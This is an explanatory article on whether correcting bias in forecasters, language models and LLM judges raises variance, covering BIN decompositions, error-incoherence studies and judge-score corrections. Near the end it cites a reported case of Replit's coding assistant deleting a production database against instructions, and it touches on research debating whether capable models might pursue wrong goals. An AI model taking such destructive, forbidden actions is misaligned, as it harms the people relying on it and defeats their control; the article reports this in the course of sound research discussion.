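
Removing English reduced the brand variance by 47%, but the brand's share of the variance rose because total variance fell by 65%. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to report variances in their original units. If a correction removed most of the occasion noise, pattern noise would make up a larger share of the remainder without having grown.

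Żatuchin's model had no terms for combinations such as brand and language, so the large residual includes stable reactions to particular combinations as well as variation between repeated answers.

Finally, the language component may come partly from the classifier. English answers received 591 of the 668 negative scores, and English was the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's sentiment training data. It is unclear from the study whether the English answers were really more negative or the classifier handled English differently.

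### When noise looks like bias

Even with known answers, a noisy model can look more biased than it is. Suppose a model's answers to one question have bias b and variance σ², and the developer estimates the bias from the average of k independent answers. The random errors in that average do not cancel completely, so

expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/k.

In the overconfidence example from the first section, correction reduced the bias from 15 to 0 and raised the standard deviation from 8 to 17. With five answers per question, the estimated squared bias is 225 + 64/5 = 237.8 before the correction and 0 + 289/5 = 57.8 after it. Taking square roots gives apparent biases of 15.4 and 7.6 points, so the correction appears to have removed only about half the bias when it actually removed all of it.

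Testing more questions does not remove this inflation, because squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Pooling all the answers into one average would nearly eliminate it, but would also let opposite errors on different questions cancel.

The solution is to subtract the expected inflation:

estimated squared bias = (average answer − correct value)² − s²/k,

where s² is the sum of the answers' squared distances from their average, divided by k − 1. An equivalent method is to multiply the errors of two different answers and average the products over all pairs. If the correct value is 70 and the answers are 60 and 90, the errors are −10 and 20, and the estimate is −200. Squared bias cannot really be negative, but the negative estimates have to stay in the average over questions. Replacing them with zero would bring back part of the inflation.

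The uncorrected calculation does not distort total error. If the developer also computes variance by dividing by k instead of k − 1, the amount added to squared bias equals the amount missing from variance. With two answers per question, a correction that exchanged bias for variance would appear to change each by only half the real amount. With 30 answers, the minimum Hägele and colleagues used in most of their tests, the calculation would show 97% of each change.

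Repeated answers from one run cannot reveal errors that they all share. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the mean squared error of an average of m samples as

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/m,

where V is the variance of one sample's error and γ is the correlation between the errors of different samples. Only the last term shrinks as m grows. In the example with a root error of 13, all answers from one run to a given prompt share the same error, so even a thousand of them would make the whole 169 look like squared bias. To estimate the bias of the corrected recipe, the developer has to average across runs and subtract the variance between them. With five corrected runs, the squared error of the average is 9 + (16 + 144)/5 = 41. Subtracting the 32 that comes from variation between runs leaves the true squared bias of 9.

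When developers score stated confidence against single right-or-wrong answers, the result also includes the irreducible error described in the first section. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this error. Estimating the model's success rate on each question from several graded attempts reduces the error but does not remove it. For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, an estimate from 20 attempts still adds 2,100/20 = 105 to the squared error.

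None of these subtractions can correct a judge that makes systematic mistakes when text is messy. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied automated judges of social bias, here meaning prejudice. The judges decided whether each of 3,822 responses favored one of two people or neither. The researchers then added typos to about 30% of the words and ran the judges again. Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only two from biased to neutral. GPT-5.4 changed 30 and 24, a difference that chance could explain.

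Ryu and colleagues did not establish whether the original verdicts were right, and they used rules to generate the typos. Still, Llama's errors ran almost entirely in one direction, so averaging over more responses would not remove them. If a correction makes a model's writing more informal or careless, a judge like this could rate it as more biased even when the content has not changed. A developer can check for this by having the judge score the same answers with and without added typos.

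## What happened when human forecasters were trained against bias

Between 2011 and 2015, researchers tested a correction for bias on thousands of human forecasters, using control groups and questions whose answers later became known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a tournament in which university teams forecast world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran the experiments on its volunteers.

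Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe three treatments. The first was a 45-minute probability course that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to avoid overconfidence and other common biases. The second put forecasters in teams that discussed questions on a website. The researchers assigned people to these two treatments at random. The third, called tracking, put the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year, called "superforecasters", together in elite teams.

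Forecasters aimed for a low Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training improved these scores by 6% to 11% over four years. Total error fell, but the score alone doesn't show whether the drop came from lower bias or lower variance.

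### Useful variation and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces BIN, a statistical model that splits the variance of forecasts into a part that tracks events and a part that does not.

A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both flips land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the flips should always say 0.25, while one who sees the first flip should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. The second forecaster's answers still average 0.25, but they have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which is the information in the forecasts, is also 0.0625.

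A third forecaster sees the first flip and an unrelated one, wrongly believes these are the two that count, and so says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The average forecast is again 0.25, so there is no bias. The variance rises to 0.1875, but the covariance with the outcome is still only 0.0625, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

| Forecaster | Bias | Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
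|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Sees nothing, thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Sees the first flip | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first flip and an unrelated one | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The scores follow from the decomposition in the first section once the target is random:

expected Brier score = variance of the outcome + bias² − information + noise.

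Seeing the first flip makes the forecasts more varied and more accurate. A correction that raises variance can therefore lower total error if it adds more information than noise. The fourth forecaster has the same information as the third but does worse than someone who sees nothing.

### Forecasters who don't know their own errors

Real events have no coin flips to count, so the BIN model gives each event an unobserved score with a variance of 1. The event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster estimates the score. Bias is the average difference between the estimate and the score, information is the covariance between them, and noise is the rest of the estimate's variance. Estimates of the score have no upper or lower limit, whereas probabilities are bounded, so a large bias on the probability scale leaves less room for noise.

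The forecaster turns an estimate into a probability by dividing it by √(1 − information) and applying the normal cumulative curve. This step assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they did, they would subtract the bias and make their forecasts less extreme to allow for the noise. With information γ and noise δ, the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of someone with no bias, no noise and information of γ²/(γ + δ). For example, however many forecasts the researchers collected, they couldn't distinguish a forecaster with information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4 who made these corrections from one with information of 0.2 and no noise.

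The assumption is plausible here because people can improve their Brier score by removing any error they know about. Satopää and colleagues also tested the model in a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of programmed players in a repeated game. The researchers gave one group extra rounds to study, altered moves at random for a second, and altered moves in only one direction for a third. The model's estimates reflected these changes in information, noise and bias.

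### What the treatments changed

The main analysis uses forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The researchers rescored the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. In the table below, the number in parentheses is the estimated probability that the treatment improved that component.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
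| Individuals: untrained → trained | 0.46 → 0.45 (0.86) | 0.34 → 0.34 (0.52) | 0.91 → 0.70 (1.00) | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Teams: untrained → trained | 0.42 → 0.40 (0.77) | 0.29 → 0.35 (0.97) | 0.80 → 0.51 (1.00) | 0.18 → 0.16 |
| Untrained: individuals → teams | 0.51 → 0.44 (0.99) | 0.21 → 0.32 (1.00) | 1.07 → 0.74 (1.00) | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| Trained: individuals → teams | 0.42 → 0.31 (1.00) | 0.31 → 0.45 (1.00) | 0.77 → 0.54 (1.00) | 0.19 → 0.14 |
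| Trained teams → superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 (0.73) | 0.44 → 0.60 (1.00) | 0.65 → 0.28 (1.00) | 0.14 → 0.08 |

Noise fell in every comparison, but only teaming clearly reduced bias. Among people working alone, the course barely reduced bias. The estimates imply that untrained forecasters gave an average probability of about 38% to changes that happened about 19% of the time, and that training lowered this average to about 37%. The drop in noise reduced the expected Brier score by 6.2%, while the drop in bias reduced it by only 0.8%.

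The results were the opposite of what the trade-off claim predicts. The Good Judgment Project designed its training course to reduce bias, but the course mainly made forecasts less noisy. In the teams, where bias clearly fell, noise fell too, and total error dropped by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from past frequencies stabilized people's forecasts, though they warn about hindsight in this explanation. Training may also have helped people distinguish probabilities such as 90% (odds of 9 to 1) and 95% (19 to 1). The tracking result is weaker evidence about causes because the researchers chose superforecasters for their accuracy, which excluded very noisy forecasters.

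Superforecasters were more biased than ordinary teams at one point, about ten days before questions closed, when their forecasts of change were too low on average. The researchers suspect that some forecasters were trying to finish first, since rounding a small probability down to zero usually improves the score slightly but in rare cases hurts it badly.

### Overconfidence counts as noise

BIN's definition of noise is broad, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a forecaster says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time, and equally often says 5% for events that happen 20% of the time. The forecasts average 50%, which matches how often the events happen, so there is no overall bias. But every forecast is 15 points too extreme. BIN classifies this kind of overconfidence as noise, even though it is stable and predictable.

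The course warned people about overconfidence, so some of the "noise" it removed may have been overconfidence. BIN also has only one bias value for each group of forecasters, so its noise term can include level noise, pattern noise and errors that everyone makes on a given type of question, along with real randomness.

Noise can create bias on the ordinary probability scale. With a base rate of 19%, the noise estimated for untrained individuals would raise their average forecast to about 26% even if their bias were zero, because random errors can raise a low probability further than they can lower it.

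These labels help explain why accounts of the training differ. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved both calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and resolution (how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't). Removing noise from forecasts improves both. Total error clearly fell in the tournament, but the results can't show how much of the improvement came from steadier judgment and how much from less overconfidence.

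### Averaging forecasts and correcting the average

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up on the same tournament by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied BIN to methods of combining many people's forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, the noise reduction lowered the expected Brier score by 0.07, but more bias and less information raised it by 0.02. Bias rose because averaging probabilities tends to pull the result toward 50%. Converting the forecasts to an unbounded scale before averaging largely avoided this.

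Recalibration comes closer to a feedback correction. It uses past outcomes to learn how far to shift the average forecast up or down, and how much more or less extreme to make it. In a model that also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to better forecasters, recalibration produced nearly all the reduction in bias. But it seemed to add noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, especially for untrained teams, the group with the least data. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a method learns accidental patterns in past data. This matches the prediction in the second section that errors in estimating a correction add variance. Even so, recalibrating the average was about as accurate as the more complicated methods.

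### The same test on a language model

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used BIN to analyze a language model before and after feedback training. They trained GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each forecast according to what happened. They did this with each of five reward formulas, all proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected reward by reporting its true probability. They then drew five forecasts for each of 965 new questions.

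The table shows how much each component changed the original model's expected Brier score. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Observed Brier score (0.186 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.165 |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% | 0.173 |

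Unlike the human forecasters, the model improved mainly through lower bias. Noise rose under two of the five rewards, so feedback can lower bias and raise noise at the same time, but the extra noise did not cancel the gain from lower bias. Under Beta(8,8), it cancelled less than half of that gain, and better information reduced error further. Under the spherical reward, the increase in noise was tiny, and it became a decrease when the researchers counted only one forecast per question.

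The extra noise probably did not come from more random answers, because the scatter between repeated answers seems to have shrunk under every reward. Taking the median of five forecasts helps by cancelling this scatter, and it lowered the original model's Brier score by 0.0073 but the trained models' scores by only 0.0026 to 0.0038. Overconfidence may explain the Beta(8,8) result instead. That reward scores forecasts of 2% and 10% almost the same, so it does little to discourage forecasts that are too extreme.

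Most of these results come from a single training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues trained three models with the logarithmic reward and three with the Brier reward, and all six beat the original model's score. The logarithmic reward again produced less noise.

### Corrections that left people no more accurate

Research on performance ratings better supports the claim that total error stays the same. Managers who rate employees often score everyone too high (leniency) and let one impression influence every score (halo). *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* notes that training raters to avoid such errors reduces them but has virtually no effect on accuracy. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) found that this training reduced halo but not leniency, and left accuracy unchanged. Adding it to a separate program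 aimed at accuracy made the ratings less accurate.

A likely reason is that the raters learned to give everyone lower scores that varied more across skills. But some employees are good at everything, and this habit is wrong for them. In BIN's terms, the raters lost information. If information falls by as much as squared bias, total error stays the same without any increase in noise.

People told to correct a bias may also adjust by different amounts. A 1994 review by the psychologists Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), found that warning people about a bias eliminated it in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little. *Flexible correction processes in social judgment* (White, Petty and Wegener, 1998) found that a speaker's likability swayed people, but not when the researchers asked them to remove any bias from their judgments.

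Even with an average effect of zero, there could still be many individual errors. If each person subtracts their own guess at the bias, differences between the guesses add variance, just as errors in a developer's estimate do in the second section. By the same formula, total error stays the same only if the standard deviation of the guesses is as large as the bias.

People can also overshoot in the same direction, which creates a new bias rather than noise. In an experiment described in *Overcorrection*, participants compared two job candidates, each with two positive recommendation letters. The second candidate also had a negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants should then have rated the candidates equally, but they preferred the second.

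## Bias and variance when an answer is simply right or wrong

Forecasts and performance ratings can be too high or too low, so a correction can replace errors in one direction with errors in both. Many tests of language models instead score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The correct value is always 1, so no score can be too high, and a rise in variance cannot exactly cancel a reduction in bias on any single question.

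### One question

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt. Its average score is p, which is 1 − p short of the correct value, so its squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance over repeated answers is p(1 − p). Adding the two gives

total error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p,

which is just the rate of wrong answers.

| Chance of a right answer | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
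|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a model goes from always getting a question wrong to getting it right half the time, its variance rises from zero to its maximum of 0.25. Its squared bias falls by 0.75, so its total error halves, from 1 to 0.5. Rising variance can therefore be a sign of progress. Once the model is right more than half the time, further improvement lowers the variance too.

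On a single question, a correction can lower bias and raise variance, as the claim requires. But it can't leave total error unchanged, because lowering the bias raises p, the probability of a right answer, and total error falls by exactly as much as p rises.

### A whole test

Averaged over many questions, total error is 1 minus the model's accuracy. It stays flat only if gains on some questions offset losses on others. If a is the overall accuracy and s² is the variance of p from question to question, then

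average squared bias = (1 − a)² + s²

average variance = a(1 − a) − s².

A correction that leaves a unchanged and reduces s² lowers the average squared bias and raises the average variance by the same amount, as in the hypothesis.

Suppose users suggest an answer to every question on a two-option test, and the suggestions are right on half of the questions and wrong on the other half. A model that always agrees is right on the first half and wrong on the second, so its average squared bias is 0.5 and its variance is zero. If a correction teaches it to ignore the suggestion and pick at random, it is right half the time on every question. Average squared bias falls to 0.25, variance rises to 0.25, and total error is still 0.5. A developer who tested only the false suggestions would see agreement fall from 100% to 50% and conclude that the correction had worked.

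A better correction might leave the model right on 80% of attempts when the user is wrong and on 90% when the user is right. Variance would still rise, from zero to 0.125, but total error would drop from 0.5 to 0.15.

When each answer is either right or wrong, accuracy is enough to measure total error. Any study that reports accuracy on the same questions before and after a correction has therefore measured the change in total error. Researchers need repeated answers to each question only to separate that error into bias and variance.

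### Variance as a share of error

Hägele and colleagues conducted the largest study of how error in language models divides into bias and variance. They calculate error-incoherence, variance's share of total error, by dividing the sum of the variances over a set of questions by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are all inconsistent.

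With right-or-wrong scoring and squared error, variance's share of the error on one question is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, where p is the model's success rate on that question. The share is undefined when p is 1, because there is no error to divide. Over a whole test, the share is a − s²/(1 − a), where a is the average success rate and s² is the variance of the success rate across questions. The share is zero for a model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong, and 0.5 for a model that is right half the time on every question.

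This arithmetic applies to SWE-bench, a test in the study that asks agents to fix reported bugs in real software. Each fix passes or fails a set of automated checks, and the study scores each check as 1 or 0.

For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance. The error of one sample is −log of the probability it gives to the correct option. The decomposition is

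average error = KL(correct answer ‖ average prediction) + average of KL(average prediction ‖ sample).

The first term replaces squared bias, and the second is the variance. The "average prediction" is a geometric mean. To compute it, we average the logarithm of each option's probability over the samples, exponentiate the results, and rescale them to sum to 1.

For example, a model choosing between two options might give the correct one a probability of 0.9 in one sample and 0.1 in another. The errors are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The normalized geometric mean gives each option 0.5, so the bias term is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The remaining 0.51, or 42% of the error, is variance.

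### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and from MMLU. They collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so their variance includes the effects of both changing the examples and resampling. They also ran the 500 SWE-bench tasks 30 times.

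The clearest result is that variance's share of the error rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at their median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. This does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a run may be long because the model has already strayed from its usual approach. When the researchers used a setting to allow the models more reasoning, variance's share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

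As the Qwen3 models grew, the share fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

In a synthetic task, the researchers trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models chose each step without randomness, so the variance came from different starting points, not from resampling.

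These experiments varied reasoning and scale. None compared a model before and after a feedback correction, so they do not test the trade-off claim directly. They do show that variance can become a larger share of total error while total error falls. In the overconfidence example, a correction that cut the bias from 15 to 4 and the standard deviation from 8 to 6 would lower total error from 289 to 52. Variance would fall by nearly half, from 64 to 36, but its share of the error would rise from 22% to 69%.

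### What a share leaves out

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the share of error that is variance does not show how large or dangerous the errors are. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, but that is no reason to expect the model to be harmless. A broken model that gives the same output for every input, meanwhile, is perfectly "coherent". The post also disputes the conclusions about model size. For the Gemma 3 models, the share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. In the synthetic task, the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, so that bias is poor evidence about whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

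In a reply below the post, one of the paper's authors accepted part of this. The author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent, and say they care mainly about what the errors look like, not how often they occur. This is a fair defense of the measure as a description of errors, but it means that the share alone can't show whether a correction made a model better or safer.

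Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these things separately. Their score for consistent outcomes on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance to its maximum, 0.25. An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so this score too can fall as the agent improves. They rate the severity of rule violations on its own scale. They keep safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

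The Kullback–Leibler version has a more technical problem when each answer is a single letter. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The table also gives the share under right-or-wrong squared error for comparison.

| Votes for the correct option | Votes for the two wrong options | Kullback–Leibler share | Right-or-wrong share |
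|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.997 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.940 | 0.333 |

A single-letter answer is treated as a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the code replaces each zero with about 10⁻¹². Geometric averaging then turns a one-vote lead among nine answers into odds of about 22 to 1. If the leading option is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and almost all the error counts as variance. The answers in the first two rows are equally repeatable, but variance's share of the error is eight times as high in the first row because the usual answer there is correct.

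This can make variance's share of error rise in larger models simply because they are more accurate. Graham and colleagues recalculated the MMLU results for three model families with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. Larger models therefore varied less, even where variance made up more of their remaining error. The results for Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models are less affected by this problem because the researchers asked those models for a probability for each option. Hägele and colleagues also found similar patterns with a squared-error version of the measure, which also tends to rise with accuracy.

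Graham and colleagues' main experiment is more relevant to the effects of further training. They asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had an automated judge sort the answers into positions that contradicted one another. The questions were chosen to have one clear reading and an obvious or important answer. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code gave about 2.4. Two other versions, trained on politically slanted answers about economics, also gave more contradictory answers, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data brought them back to the original model's level.

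Training on a narrow set of examples can evidently add sampling variance, which supports the second premise. But this training introduced faults instead of removing them, and the experiment did not measure how bias and total error changed. The model fine-tuned on insecure code also scored 16 percentage points lower on a mathematics test than before, so some of its inconsistency may reflect lost ability.

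### When averaging helps

Averaging repeated answers can help one model much more than another with the same total error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, and bias did not change.

In the overconfidence example, the average of four independent reports had a squared error of 241 before the correction and about 72 after it. With 16 reports, the figures were 229 and 18. A correction that makes single reports worse can still be worthwhile if reports are averaged. If the standard deviation had risen to 20 instead of 17, one report would have a squared error of 400, up from 289 before the correction, but the mean of four would have a squared error of 100.

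Averaging helps less when the reports share errors. If half of the corrected model's variance came from something all four reports share, such as a misleading phrase in the prompt, their average would have an error of about 181, still below 241 but far above 72.

Multiple-choice answers raise a further difficulty because a user usually wants one option, not an average. The common solution is a majority vote. Wang points out that averaging repeated scores leaves a model's mean score unchanged, but voting changes it. Voting favors the model's most common answer, right or wrong. On a question with two options, a vote of nine answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 73%, but lowers a 40% chance to 27%.

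With more options, the result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model is right 40% of the time and divides its errors equally among three wrong options, the right answer will nearly always win a large enough vote. If all its errors fall on one option, that option will nearly always win instead. Total error is 0.6 in both cases.

Real models often repeat their mistakes. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that wrong answers from one model often concentrate on a single option. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting backfired on 56.6% of a set of hard GPQA problems for one family of small models and on 65.7% for another.

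Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. Each model has the same parameters either way, so differences in training cannot explain the results. In all ten comparisons across five tests, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which most answers were wrong fell by a factor of about 2.7. Total error fell while the remaining errors became more stable, which is the reverse of what the trade-off claim predicts for feedback.

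This finding is compatible with a rising error-incoherence. If c is the chance that two wrong answers match, the squared-error share for single-letter answers to one question is

[1 + p − c(1 − p)]/2.

Greater accuracy raises the share and more closely matching errors lower it, so the net effect can go either way.

Neither averaging nor voting helps much once an agent has acted on an answer. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent usually cannot reset the world and try again, and that variance tends to accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

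In such work, a stable error may even be preferable to a random one. If two agents each mishandle 5% of their tasks, one always on the same recognizable type and the other at random, each at first has a 64% chance of at least one failure in 20 tasks. Once the operators notice the pattern, they can stop giving the first agent that type of task. They can't do this for the second agent, because its past failures don't help predict the next one.

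## Correcting the judges and rewards that supply the feedback

People can't check every answer a model gives, so developers often have a second language model, called a judge, mark answers right or wrong. They use its verdicts to measure the model's accuracy and to reward it in training. Judges make systematic mistakes too, but a simple formula can correct their scores. We can calculate exactly how much bias this correction removes and how much variance it adds.

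### How a judge misestimates accuracy

Let θ be the true share of right answers, q1 the judge's chance of recognizing a right answer, and q0 its chance of recognizing a wrong one. The judge accepts a share q1 of the right answers and 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so the share it marks as right is

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

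corrected accuracy = (p̂ + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1),

where p̂ is the share of a sample that the judge marked as right. The formula requires q0 + q1 to be above 1, which means that the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.8 and the true accuracy is 0.7. The judge wrongly rejects 14% of all answers and wrongly accepts 9%, so the raw score averages 0.65, five points too low. The correction turns 0.65 into (0.65 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.7, which removes the bias. But dividing by 0.5 multiplies the variance by four, as stretching a compressed scale did in the second section.

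The variance here is over different samples of answers and the judge's mistakes on them. With n judged answers it is 0.65 × 0.35/n = 0.2275/n for the raw score and 0.91/n for the corrected one. If the developer knows q0 and q1, the two total errors are equal when

0.05² + 0.2275/n = 0.91/n,

which gives n = 273. The table shows total error in squared percentage points.

| Judged answers | Raw score | Corrected score |
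|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.8 | 91.0 |
| 273 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 27.3 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 25.2 | 0.9 |

With 273 answers, the correction removes the bias but quadruples the variance, leaving total error exactly the same. The correction raises total error with fewer answers and lowers it with more. Even at 273, applying only half the correction would lower total error to 25.

The number of answers needed before correction reduces total error depends on the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 0.6, the judge wrongly accepts 12% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 12%. These mistakes cancel, so the raw score is unbiased and correction only adds variance. If the true accuracy is 0.3, the raw score averages 0.45, and correction reduces total error after just 33 answers.

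The raw score also understates improvement. If training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, this judge's score rises only from 60% to 65%.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

In practice, developers have to estimate q0 and q1 by having people label some of the answers that the judge has marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected score when the labels include m0 wrong answers and m1 right ones:

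[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1]/(q0 + q1 − 1)².

Only the first term shrinks as the judge marks more answers. In the example, 200 randomly chosen human labels would cover about 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones. The last two terms would then contribute 35 squared points, more than the 25 that the correction removes, so the raw score would have a lower total error no matter how many answers the judge marked. The corrected score would need at least 280 human labels to match the raw score's total error.

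The developer could also ignore the judge and average the 200 human labels, which gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of only 10.5. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than this. By their formula, a judge that is equally good with right and wrong answers has to recognize at least 85% of each. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

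Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two sources differently. It starts from the human average and adjusts it using the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the human-labeled answers).

If both sets come from the same population, the difference in parentheses averages zero. Any fixed weight λ therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, and the choice of weight affects only the variance. Plain PPI sets λ to 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose the weight that minimizes variance, which for an average is

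λ = covariance of human and judge labels/[(1 + r) × variance of judge labels],

where r is the number of human-labeled answers divided by the number of others. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is zero and the method relies on the human labels alone.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan–Gladen is closely related to this formula, with λ = 1/(q0 + q1 − 1). In the example, that weight is 2, while the best weight is about 0.46. The table uses large-sample formulas to compare the methods, again in squared percentage points, with 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of judged answers.

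| Method | Weight λ | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | – | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.46 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The last four methods remove the same bias, but the highest variance among them is more than four times the lowest. Most of the variance that Rogan–Gladen adds therefore comes from how it uses the judge and could be avoided while still removing the bias.

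### Corrected scores on real data

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that Rogan–Gladen has a higher large-sample variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They also used human votes to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept 10% of the votes as human labels and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are nearly useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1. But in several of the comparisons, the interval for the uncorrected score never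 contained the true win rate.

The judges may have added little here. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and the standard formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from that many human labels alone.

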